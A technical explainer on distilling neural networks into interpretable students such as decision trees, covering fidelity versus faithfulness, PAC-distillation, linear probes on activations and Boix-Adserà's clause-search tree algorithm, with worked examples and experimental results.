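# Distilling neural networks into interpretable models built on extracted high-level features

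## Distillation, features and fidelity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network often works well but is nearly unreadable, because each answer results from thousands or billions of small arithmetic steps and hardly any single weight means anything alone. Distillation replaces such a network, called the source network, with a simpler model that imitates it, called the student. The student must come from a chosen family of models, called the target class, such as decision trees with at most fifteen questions. A decision tree is a flow chart in which each question about the input leads down one branch or another until a leaf gives the answer.

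Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives two uses for distillation, one of which is to save computation. Bucilă and colleagues proposed distillation in 2006, under the name "model compression", to compress a large ensemble of models into one small model. Hinton and colleagues made it popular in 2015 by training the small model on the large one's output probabilities. *PACED* (2026) notes that these probabilities carry more information than bare labels. For example, a picture scored 90% "seven" and 9% "one" also teaches the small model that the seven resembles a one.

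The student need not copy its source closely for this purpose. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. The smaller students gained up to 10% on average. But on the mathematics tasks, students' scores had no statistically significant correlation with how often they agreed with their source, and students that scored well often used different reasoning steps from their source's. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) had reported that students often fail to match the predictions they learn from, and sometimes do better on new data as a result.

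The other use of distillation is to get a readable model. Someone distils the network into a class of model that people can follow, then studies the student in place of the network. Here every disagreement between the two is a defect, because a reader of the student will believe something false about the network at that point. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites Cynthia Rudin's well-known warning that an approximate stand-in adds another layer of opacity and possible error to the one already there.

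### Students that copy inputs and outputs

Some methods treat the source network as a black box and fit a student to its inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), does this with a decision tree as the student. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides the examples among the branches. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the questions on the path so far and labels them by running the network, so that it has at least 1,000 examples before it chooses each question. It first expands the leaf that contributes most to the remaining disagreement with the network, measured as (share of inputs reaching the leaf) × (1 − agreement with the network). A limit of 15 questions keeps the tree small.

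On a heart-disease data set with 303 examples and 13 input features, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%. A tree learned directly from the data by the standard C4.5 algorithm classified 71.0% correctly. The extracted tree gave the same answer as the network on 94.1% of test cases. Across Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, this agreement ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The heart-disease tree is readable because it tests quantities that already mean something to a doctor.

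Images have no such quantities. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained trees on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each node i has a filter wᵢ, with one learned weight per pixel, and a learned offset bᵢ. It sends the image x to the right with probability σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how abrupt the choice is. Each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the ten digits. A tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% when its training targets also included the network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21%.

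The student is accurate, but its decisions are hard to interpret. Frosst and Hinton explain a decision by listing the filters on the path from the root to the leaf. For a single MNIST digit, that means eight filters with 784 weights each, one per pixel, or 6,272 weights in total. Some filters do make sense. In a smaller tree, one node separates 3 from 8 by looking for the two strokes that would close the 3. But nothing in the training encourages filters to match patterns that have names, and a node near the root has to split ten digits into two groups. A tree that tested one pixel at a time would be no better. "Is pixel 412 dark?" is a clear question, but the answer gives almost no information about the digit and can change if the writer starts two pixels further left. The problem is that both trees use pixels as their features, and greater accuracy wouldn't fix that. The tree also doesn't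 show how the network recognises a 3. Frosst and Hinton say the tree "works in a completely different way", and they wanted to use it in place of the network.

### Features read from the activations

A network that recognises digits well probably computes something more useful than single pixels along the way, which is why its internal computations are worth examining. A network consists of layers of units called neurons, and the number that a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. The representation φ(x) is the vector of m internal activations on input x. Boix-Adserà usually includes all the neurons, while others include only the last layer before the output. A candidate feature is a function of the input, read from or tested against the representation, that the student may use as a building block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves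 "feature" for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. A candidate has not yet been shown to have that causal effect.

The usual instrument for reading one is a linear probe: a linear function of the representation, fitted on sample inputs to predict a given feature g. Whether probes can find what a student needs depends on the linear representation hypothesis. In Boix-Adserà's version, it holds for a collection of features if each feature g in the collection has a weight vector w such that

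w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input x, with ‖w‖ ≤ τ.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and τ is a fixed bound. To see what the bound does, suppose a toy network's input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its representation has two neurons. The first computes x₁ + x₂, and the second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. The feature "both bits are 1" is then the second neuron, so w = (0, 1), of length 1. "Exactly one bit is 1" is the first neuron minus twice the second, so w = (1, −2), of length about 2.24. The hypothesis therefore holds for both features when τ = 3, but only for the first when τ = 2. It fails for the feature "x₁ is 1" at every τ, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical activations, so no function of the representation can tell them apart.

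Without a bound on the weights w, a large representation might yield almost any function through huge weights whose contributions nearly cancel, and a successful probe would mean little. The error can only be estimated from samples, so the test needs a margin. With high probability, Boix-Adserà's probe accepts a feature if some w within the bound has mean squared error at most ε, and rejects it if every such w has error at least 2ε. Between these cases, it may accept or reject.

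The linear representation hypothesis is always relative to a particular set of features, so distillation only requires linearity for the features used to build the student. Barez and colleagues call linearity a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

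Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness are easily confused measures of a student. Accuracy is the share of inputs the student answers correctly. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the source network's on a stated set or distribution of inputs. Faithfulness is whether the student uses the same features and steps as the source network. Other work uses the terms more loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" are used for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour, with several competing formulas. Faithfulness as defined here is close to the informal definition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces to Jacovi and Goldberg, which is that an explanation should reflect the model's actual reasoning.

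An invented case pulls the three apart. A network sorts 100 photographs into boats and cars. The set contains 30 boats on water, 20 boats on trailers, 30 cars on roads and 20 cars parked beside water. The network has learned to answer "boat" whenever the picture contains water, so it is right 60 times. All the pictures with water happen to come from one harbour photographer, who stamps a mark in the corner, and no other picture has the mark. Four students each answer "boat" on the strength of a single test:

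| The student's test | Accuracy | Fidelity | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any water | 60% | 100% | Yes |
| A hull | 100% | 60% | No |
| The photographer's mark | 60% | 100% | No |
| Water across nearly the whole frame (10 pictures: 6 boats, 4 cars) | 52% | 60% | Yes, with a different cut-off |

The hull student classifies the pictures most accurately but predicts the network's outputs least well. The students that test for water and for the mark have identical scores, and comparing outputs on these 100 pictures cannot distinguish them. Someone who trusted the mark student would expect the network to fail once the photographer stopped stamping the pictures.

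A milder version of the first gap appears in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear student to its outputs. The student matched the network with an R² of 0.92 (R² is the share of variation that a model accounts for, with 1 being perfect). On the true costs, the student's R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data and 0.87 for the network. With least-squares fits, apart from sampling noise, a student does worse than a directly fitted linear model because it copies the linear part of the network's errors. Fidelity also varies across the inputs. On California house prices, Eshbaugh's linear student had an R² against the network of about 0.65 in the middle range of incomes and 0.29 in the lowest tenth.

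Comparing how two models respond to changes in the input tests more than whether their outputs match, but less than whether their internals do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, removes parts of the input one at a time and checks whether both models' outputs shift alike. It treats high agreement on outputs with low agreement on what drives them as a critical failure. This test would expose the third student above, since painting over the mark changes the student's answer but not the network's. Passing it would still not establish faithfulness because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two networks can compute the same outputs by different internal algorithms. The source network may therefore lack a mechanism found in the student, or have one that the student lacks.

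### PAC-learning and PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà turns the demand for fidelity into a mathematical definition by adapting PAC-learning, Leslie Valiant's 1984 account of what it means to learn from examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Both definitions measure error in the same way. For a function f, a distribution D over inputs and an approximation g,

error(g) = the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) when x is drawn from D.

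| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What f is | The true rule | The source network |
| What the algorithm receives | Sample inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) | Sample inputs x₁, …, xₙ and f itself, weights included |
| What stays unknown | D and f | D only |
| What it must return | A hypothesis g from a given class | A student g from the target class |
| Requirement | error(g) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ | error(g) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ |

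The requirement must hold for every distribution D and every f in the class under study. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must produce a student that disagrees with the network on at most 1% of inputs.

Distilling a network f is never harder than learning from labeled examples, because an algorithm that has f can compute the labels and then run any learning method. Distillation is often easier, because the algorithm can flip a single input bit and see whether the network's answer changes. A learning algorithm with a fixed set of examples can make this comparison only if the set includes such a pair. A distillation algorithm can also read φ(x), which the labels don't contain. In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) see the point of the framework as using structure inside the source, such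 as linear features, to get around some known hardness results for learning. The algorithm must still translate the weights into a tree or a program, unless the source and target classes are the same, in which case it can return f.

Since f is the source network, the error in PAC-distillation is one minus fidelity. The definition includes no measure of faithfulness. Fidelity indirectly bounds the student's accuracy, because the student can be wrong only where the network is wrong or where the two disagree. If the network is wrong on 3% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on at most 1%, the student is wrong on at most 4%.

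The definition also presupposes that the target class contains a good enough student. Most networks do not compute a small tree, even approximately, and for these there is an agnostic version, which asks the algorithm to compete with the best student available:

error(g) − (the smallest error of any model in the target class) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the best fifteen-question tree disagrees with the network on 20% of inputs, an agnostic algorithm with ε = 0.01 succeeds when it returns a tree that disagrees on 21%, even though that tree may be useless as an explanation of the network.

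### Search, then assemble

The PAC definition doesn't specify how to find the student. Boix-Adserà gives a two-phase algorithm for decision trees and proposes it as a blueprint for other target classes. The search phase tests possible features with a linear probe on φ(x) and keeps those that pass. The assembly phase considers only members of the target class built from these features and picks the one that best matches the network's outputs on sampled inputs. Boix-Adserà proves that the algorithm takes polynomial time for decision trees over uniformly random bits if the linear representation hypothesis holds for the tree's intermediate steps.

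If the search phase misses a feature that the student needs, the assembly phase cannot recover it. A superfluous feature mainly adds computing time, although with few samples it also gives the assembly phase another way to fit the network by accident. The search uses the network's activations, while the assembly in Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses only its outputs. A student can therefore consist entirely of features that are present in the network and still combine them in a way the network does not.

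How well the plan carries over to other inputs depends largely on where the candidate features come from. With bits, one can list every short combination. Photographs and sentences have no such ready-made list, so one can either choose named concepts and fit a probe to labelled examples of each, or extract directions from the activations and then work out what they represent. A common tool for the second approach is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It needs no list of concepts in advance, but someone must work out what each entry means before the student is readable.

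## A network turned into a decision tree through its internal features

Boix-Adserà works out the search-and-assemble plan in full for one kind of network, which takes a string of d bits as input and has learned a function that some small decision tree also computes. The task is to recover such a tree. An easier class of functions comes first, because distilling them doesn't require looking inside the network.

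### Juntas, where running the network is enough

A k-junta is a function of d bits that depends on only k of them. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives an example with d = 1,000. If x₁ is 1, the function outputs the opposite of x₃₇₅. Otherwise, it outputs x₈₈₈. This is a 3-junta, and the hard part is finding which three bits matter.

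Given only randomly drawn labelled examples, the obvious method is to check, for every set of three bits, whether some function of those bits fits the examples. There are 166,167,000 such sets, and in general the number grows like dᵏ. Faster methods exist for uniformly random inputs, and *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) puts the best two at about d^(0.7k) and d^(0.6k) steps. Boix-Adserà cites a conjecture that learning from noisy examples takes at least dᵏ operations. The safer conclusion is that the exponent grows with k.

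This changes if the learner can make queries, meaning it can run the network on inputs it chooses. The learner starts with two inputs that get different answers and builds a third by taking one of them and switching half of the bits where they differ to the other's values. The third input's answer must differ from one of the first two, which gives a new pair with different answers and about half as many differing bits. With 1,000 bits, ten rounds leave a pair that differs in a single bit, so the function must depend on that bit. To find the next one, the learner draws random pairs that agree on all the bits found so far until a pair gets different answers, then repeats the halving. If the function depends on any other bits, each random pair gets different answers with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. Once all k bits are known, 2ᵏ more runs fill in the truth table. For Servedio's example, that means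 about 30 runs for the halving and 8 for the table, plus the random pairs.

Boix-Adserà restates a 2016 theorem of Bshouty and Costa on query learning as a distillation result. If one run of the network takes time T, an algorithm recovers the junta exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ and without any samples from D, in time

O(T·k·log d + T·2ᵏ·log(1/δ)) + poly(2ᵏ, d),

where poly stands for some polynomial in the listed quantities. The power of d no longer grows with k. The network's architecture doesn't matter either, since the algorithm only ever runs it. Almost all the cost lies in training the network in the first place, and Boix-Adserà calls this way of working "learn first, distill later".

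### Why queries do not settle the matter for trees

A decision tree of depth r checks at most r bits for any one input, but it can check different bits for different inputs, so it may depend on as many as 2ʳ − 1 bits. Treating a depth-5 tree as a junta could therefore require a truth table on 31 bits, with over two billion rows, which is too many for anyone to read.

The best known algorithm for learning the tree from random examples, published by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler in 1989, is slow. It takes d^(O(log s)) steps when the true tree has s leaves, and it may return a tree of size d^(Ω(log s)) instead of the small one. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. The evidence depends on the hardness of "learning with errors", the problem of telling slightly noisy linear equations from random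 numbers, which underlies much of modern cryptography. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers commonly assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all trees with up to d leaves from examples under every input distribution, even if its output can be any predictor and not just a tree. Under the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, even d^(o(log d/(log log d)²)) steps are too few, which is close to the d^(O(log d)) steps that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes on such trees.

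Queries make it easy to find a good predictor. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) lists polynomial-time query algorithms that match an unknown tree with a three-layer logical formula or a polynomial. But someone who wants to understand a network already has a predictor and wants a small tree. The paper proves that finding one is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that researchers have been unable to solve quickly for decades.

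Their proof uses the problem of finding a small vertex cover in a graph, meaning a small set of vertices that touches every edge. Finding even a nearly smallest cover is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues give each vertex one input bit and define a function that outputs 1 exactly when the bits set to 1 mark the two ends of an edge. A tree for this function can start by testing the bits of the vertices in a cover. If they are all 0, no edge is possible and the tree can output 0, so a small cover gives a small tree. The proof then repeats the construction many times so that other contributions to the tree's size no longer matter. After this step, a graph without a small cover forces a large tree. Being able to query the function doesn't make the problem easier, because anyone can answer the queries from the list of edges without knowing a cover.

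The problem stays hard even if the student may be wrong on some constant fraction of inputs. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result from finding the smallest tree to finding one close to the smallest size. Koch and colleagues show that the problem also stays hard when the algorithm receives the function written out as a larger decision tree. A decision tree is easy to turn into a neural network, so full access to a network's weights can't make distillation easy in general. An efficient distillation method therefore has to use some property of the particular network.

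Small trees can be found much faster if the inputs are uniformly random bits. An algorithm that Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan published in 2022 uses queries to find one in about d²·(s/ε)^(O(log((log s)/ε))) steps. For trees of polynomial size, *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) states this bound as d^(O(log log d)), which is nearly polynomial. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the same algorithm.

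### Growing clauses from the root

Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses the linear representation hypothesis, applied to the steps of the tree. A literal is a condition on one bit, such as x₁ = 0, and a clause is a set of literals, such as {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1}. For a clause S, the function AND_S(x) is 1 if every literal in S holds and 0 otherwise. Each node of a tree has a clause S, made up of the answers that lead to it from the root, and AND_S(x) is 1 exactly when the input x reaches that node. The root's clause is empty and always holds.

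The assumption is that for every node of the tree, some weight vector of length at most τ turns the representation φ(x) into AND_S(x) exactly. The tree is unknown, so the algorithm has to search for its clauses:

1. Begin with the empty clause as the only candidate.
2. For each candidate S with i literals, fit a linear probe for AND_S, with weights no longer than τ, on uniformly random inputs. Keep S if the probe's error is within a tolerance that shrinks as i grows.
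3. Extend each kept clause by one literal in every possible way. A clause with i literals has 2(d − i) extensions, and these are the candidates with i + 1 literals.
4. Repeat up to a chosen maximum length R.

The search finds every clause that belongs to the tree, except with small probability through sampling error. Removing the last condition from a path leaves a shorter path from the same root. If {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1} is a node of the tree and x₁ is tested before x₂, then {x₁ = 0} is a node too. The network represents this shorter clause, so it passes its probe and step 3 proposes the longer one. This is why the hypothesis must cover the tree's internal nodes as well as its leaves. A clause that fails its probe is not extended, but it stays on the list and may become a leaf.

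### Assembling the tree

The second phase no longer uses the activations. For each clause S on the list, it estimates from samples of D the number

v_S = P(x reaches S and f(x) = 1) − P(x reaches S and f(x) = 0),

where f is the network. Suppose S becomes a leaf. With the label 1, it adds v_S to the student's agreement with the network minus its disagreement. With the label 0, it adds −v_S. The better label therefore adds |v_S|, and adding up the leaves of a whole tree gives

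sum of |v_S| over the leaves = 2 × (share of inputs where tree and network agree) − 1.

The best tree is the one with the largest sum. Trying all trees would take far too long, but the choice breaks into smaller ones. Let best(S, n) be the largest sum available from a subtree that starts at clause S and has at most n nodes. It is the larger of |v_S|, for stopping there, and the best value of

best(S with xⱼ = 0, a) + best(S with xⱼ = 1, b)

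over all bits xⱼ and all budgets with a + b + 1 ≤ n, provided both longer clauses are on the list. Since a clause is a set, the order of the questions that led to it makes no difference, and the algorithm solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. This is dynamic programming. If every v_S is accurate to within ε/s, where s now counts all the tree's nodes, the estimated sum for any tree of that size is accurate to within ε.

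### A small tree extracted by hand

Suppose the inputs are 100 uniformly random bits and the network computes this rule: answer x₂ if x₁ = 0, and x₃ if x₁ = 1. The other 97 bits do nothing. Give the network four neurons:

- n₀, which is always 1
- n₁ = x₁
- n₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- n₃ = x₁ + x₃ − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The network's output is n₂ + n₃. The tree has seven nodes, and all seven clauses are linear in the neurons:

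| Clause | Share of inputs that reach it | v_S | AND_S from the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | n₀ |
| x₁ = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | n₀ − n₁ |
| x₁ = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | n₁ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | n₀ − n₁ − n₂ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | n₂ |
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | n₁ − n₃ |
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | n₃ |

The weight vector for {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0} is the longest, with length √3, so the hypothesis holds with τ = √3.

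At length 1 there are 200 candidates. The probes for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 fit perfectly. When x₁ = 1, the neurons carry no information about x₂, so the best prediction for the x₂ = 1 probe on those inputs is 1/2. This gives a mean squared error of 1/8 overall, and the algorithm rejects errors of 1/8 or more at this length. The probes for x₃ have the same error, and those for the irrelevant bits do worse. Only the two x₁ clauses are kept, each with 198 extensions, so the final list has 1 + 200 + 396 = 597 clauses, compared with 20,001 in a full list of clauses with up to two literals.

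The four leaves of the true tree contribute 1/4 each, so the sum is 1 and the agreement is (1 + 1)/2 = 100%. For a tree that splits only on x₂, the leaf with x₂ = 1 has v = 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1/4, because the network outputs 1 on three quarters of those inputs. By symmetry, v = −1/4 for the leaf with x₂ = 0. The absolute values sum to 1/2, so the agreement is 75%. A tree that splits only on x₁ has a sum of 0 and an agreement of 50%, the same as random guessing.

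So a greedy algorithm, which always picks the most informative question next, would start with x₂ or x₃. Its tree would then need five questions in total to reproduce the rule exactly, whereas the true tree has three. Dynamic programming avoids this because it scores x₁ by what the later questions can achieve.

The example also shows how much the algorithm depends on its assumption. In the original network, the probe finds the tree's top question in n₁, a neuron that the output n₂ + n₃ does not use. Deleting n₁ therefore changes none of the network's answers, but the inputs that begin 000 and 100 then produce identical activations, so no probe can tell x₁ = 0 from x₁ = 1 on them. The best fit has an error of 1/8 for x₁ and 5/32 for x₂ and x₃. All 200 one-literal clauses fail, the search stops, and the best tree the assembly phase can build is a single question with 75% agreement. The algorithm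 thus produces very different students from two networks that have the same outputs and are both equivalent to the same seven-node tree.

### Why few clauses survive

The search is fast only if the probes reject nearly all clauses. With d = 100, there are about 2.5 billion clauses of up to five literals. The bound on the weights prevents even a large network from fitting most of them, as a short calculation shows.

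Replace each bit xⱼ by σⱼ = 2xⱼ − 1, which is −1 or 1. The literal xⱼ = 1 becomes (1 + σⱼ)/2, the literal xⱼ = 0 becomes (1 − σⱼ)/2, and a clause is the product of its literals. For example, {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1} becomes

(1 − σ₁)(1 + σ₂)/4 = 1/4 − σ₁/4 + σ₂/4 − σ₁σ₂/4.

The last term contains the product of all the clause's variables, called their parity. In a clause with k literals, the parity's coefficient is +2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ. On uniformly random inputs, the parities of two different sets of variables are uncorrelated, and the square of a parity is 1. A parity's coefficient in any function is therefore the average of the function times that parity.

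Suppose now that w·φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every x, with ‖w‖ ≤ τ. Let A be the set of variables in S, and let c_A be the average of φ(x) times the parity of A, which is a vector with one entry per neuron. Multiplying both sides by the parity and averaging gives w·c_A = ±2⁻ᵏ. Since w has length at most τ, the vector c_A must have length at least 2⁻ᵏ/τ, so

‖c_A‖² ≥ 4⁻ᵏ/τ².

Bessel's inequality says that the squared coefficients of a function on uncorrelated parities cannot add up to more than the function's mean square. Applied to all the neurons together, it says that the sum of ‖c_A‖² over all sets A is at most E‖φ‖², the mean squared length of the representation. Each set of variables with a representable clause uses up at least 4⁻ᵏ/τ² of this total, so there are at most 4ᵏ·τ²·E‖φ‖² such sets. Each set has 2ᵏ clauses, because every variable can appear as 0 or as 1. Altogether,

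number of representable clauses with k literals ≤ 8ᵏ·τ²·E‖φ‖².

The number of inputs, d, does not appear. In the example above, τ² = 3 and E‖φ‖² = 2, so at most 64 × 3 × 2 = 384 two-literal clauses can be representable, out of 19,800. The limit would still be 384 with a million input bits. (The actual number is four.)

Boix-Adserà proves a version of this bound with a longer proof that uses determinants and allows probes that fit only approximately. The resulting limit, 16·8ᵏ·τ²·E‖φ‖², is larger by a constant factor. The tolerance in the printed lemma is wrong, however. The lemma allows probes a mean squared error of up to 2^(−k−2), while its proof uses the stricter 2^(−2k−4). For two literals, the printed tolerance is 1/16, which is exactly the error from leaving out the parity term that the argument needs. A representation consisting of a constant and the 100 input bits σⱼ, with no interaction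 between bits, would then pass all 19,800 two-literal clauses, although the lemma's limit for it is 19,392. Using the stricter tolerance in the search fixes this. Each probe then needs more samples, but the running time keeps the same general form.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the network computes a tree with s nodes and depth r exactly, that the hypothesis holds with bound τ for all of the tree's clauses, and that φ(x) has m entries and length at most B. One evaluation of the network counts as one step. The algorithm then PAC-distils the network into a tree of size s, with error at most ε and failure probability at most δ. Its running time is

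- poly(d, m, 1/ε, s, log(1/δ), τ, B) if the inputs are uniformly random bits
- poly(d, m, 1/ε, s, 2ʳ, log(1/δ), τ, B) for any other distribution.

The factor 2ʳ comes from searching all the way down to depth r, since the limit on surviving clauses grows like 8ᵏ. On uniform inputs the search can stop early. A fraction 2⁻ᴿ of inputs reaches each node at depth R, and there are at most s such nodes, so cutting the tree off at depth log₂(s/ε) lowers agreement by at most ε. For a tree with 1,000 nodes and ε = 0.01, that is depth 17. Under another distribution, most inputs might go down one long branch, and cutting it off could greatly reduce agreement. The factor 2ʳ matters little for a balanced tree, where it is about as large as s, but for a tree that is one long chain of a hundred questions it is about 10³⁰. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether an algorithm can avoid the factor.

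In theory, using the network's internal features doesn't gain much over queries on uniform inputs, because the query algorithm of Blanc and colleagues is already almost polynomial and needs no assumption about the network's internals. The gain is larger for other distributions, where the best known query algorithm for finding the smallest tree takes exponential time. The theorem doesn't contradict the NP-hardness proof. The hard functions in that proof have small but very deep trees, and a representation that satisfied the theorem's hypothesis for them would already encode the solution to the hard problem.

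Boix-Adserà wants to build a wider theory on results like this one. If an efficient algorithm can distil every model in a class F into a model in a class G, then F should count as at least as interpretable as G, because anyone given a model from F could convert it and read the result. Juntas are then at least as interpretable as trees, since testing the k relevant bits one after another gives a tree of depth k. Networks that satisfy the hypothesis for a tree they compute also qualify, although nobody could read their weights. This standard measures how hard a model is to translate and assumes that people can read the result, which is doubtful for a tree with 1,000 nodes. Le and Weber have extended the theorem to networks that run simple algorithms on graphs.

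The assumption of an exact linear fit on every input is too strong for any real trained network. Boix-Adserà defines approximate fits and expects the guarantee to carry over to them, but states the theorem only for exact ones. Several papers give the hypothesis some theoretical support. They prove that, in certain settings, a network trained by gradient descent on one junta can then represent every junta on the same variables, with weights whose length depends only on k. Before training, some of those juntas would have needed weights of length at least d^(Ω(k)).

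These proofs also imply that the student may not be faithful to the network. If training on a function of x₁, x₂ and x₃ makes every clause on those three bits easy to read, then the probes cannot distinguish the clauses of one particular tree from the rest. When several trees compute the same function, the assembly phase has to choose between them, and the order of questions in the extracted tree may be unrelated to the order in which the network computes.

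### The experiment

To test whether trained networks satisfy the hypothesis, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees over 100 input bits at each depth from 2 to 5, and trained a five-layer residual network (a common type in which each layer adds its result to its input) on random inputs labelled by each tree. Each network trained on 100,000 examples for trees of depth 2 to 4, and a million for depth 5. The test was whether the algorithm could recover each tree from its network.

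The implementation departs from the theorem in one respect. It has no fixed tolerance and no bound τ. It fits each probe on 1,000 samples, measures the error on 10,000 others, and at each length keeps the k clauses with the lowest error. (This k is a setting of the search and has nothing to do with the k of a k-junta.)

| Depth | Clauses kept (k) | Share of inputs on which the extracted tree was right, for each of the five trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes |
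|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.87, 1.00 | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.87, 0.81, 0.88, 0.74, 0.75 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.81, 0.73, 0.69, 0.72, 0.75 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.94, 0.87 | 71,525 | 0.003% |
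| 5 | 1,000 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

At depth 5 with 1,000 clauses kept, the algorithm recovered four of the five trees, and the fifth student was right on 97% of inputs. The algorithm used about 0.02% of the 2.5 billion possible probes. A search this narrow would almost always have missed the tree's clauses if they had been no easier to read from the activations than other clauses. This is good evidence that these networks represent the steps of the trees they learned, at least approximately.

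k = 10 failed partly because a full tree of depth 5 has 16 nodes at the fourth level that all need extending, and a list of ten can't hold them all. But at depth 4, only eight nodes at the third level need extending, and k = 10 still failed on all five trees. Other clauses must have fitted at least as well as the true ones, as one would expect if training makes many kinds of clauses on the relevant bits readable.

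The pruning also worked much better than the theory guarantees. For clauses with four literals, the lemma's limit is 65,536·τ²·B². There are only about 63 million such clauses over 100 bits, so the lemma doesn't rule out any of them if τB is larger than 31. Boix-Adserà reports neither τ nor B for the trained networks. The theorem therefore explains why a short search was possible, but it can't be used to predict the search's actual length.

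Looking inside networks of this size was also unnecessary. In a tree of depth 5, any bit that affects the answer does so on at least one input in sixteen. Flipping each of the 100 bits on 200 random inputs takes about 20,000 runs of the network and would almost certainly find every relevant bit. At most 31 bits are relevant, which leaves around six million possible clauses, few enough to list and pass straight to the assembly phase. The experiment has no comparison with a method like this, or with an ordinary tree learner trained on the same examples, so it tests whether the features are present but not whether reading them works better than using outputs alone.

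The choice of task limits the result further. The networks were trained on data labelled by a small tree, so a perfect student was certain to exist, and its building blocks were known in advance to be clauses over the input bits. Neither is guaranteed for a network trained on medical records or photographs. The inputs were also independent random bits, so training covered all kinds of input evenly and no bit predicted another. In real data, features are correlated, and a probe for one may succeed by detecting another. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments beyond synthetic data to future work and regards the use of linear structure as a bigger contribution than the tree algorithm. For language models, which memorise far more than any small tree could hold, the paper proposes other target classes, such as short programs with access to a large memory.

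## Targets beyond trees: graph algorithms and logic circuits

Many procedures that are easy to describe have no small decision tree, often because they repeat a step and store its results. Le and Weber extend Boix-Adserà's method to one family of such procedures, which run on graphs. A graph has n vertices, and edges connect some pairs of them. Each vertex holds one bit. In each of l rounds, an update rule replaces the bit at every vertex, and the bit at vertex n after the last round is the answer. The rule is a small decision tree that can test the vertex's number, the edges and the bits from the previous round.

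The source network takes the starting bits and the edges as input and gives the same answers as the algorithm. The student must be an algorithm of this kind, so the task is to find its rule. Le and Weber describe the student as a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each vertex using information from its neighbours, and here a tree computes the updates.

### Reachability in two steps

Two rounds are enough to determine whether vertex n can be reached from vertex 1 in at most two steps. In the first, each vertex v between 1 and n sets its bit to 1 if the edges 1–v and v–n are both present. In the second, vertex n sets its bit to 1 if the edge 1–n is present or any of those bits is 1. With 100 vertices, this takes 98 trees with two questions each and one tree with 99 questions, for a total of 295, not counting the questions that identify the vertex.

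A single tree that works directly from the edges is far larger. It can rule out a route through v either because the first edge is missing or because the first is present and the second is missing. These cases lie on different branches, and each branch must then repeat all the questions about the remaining vertices. In the two-round version, the bit at v merges the two cases.

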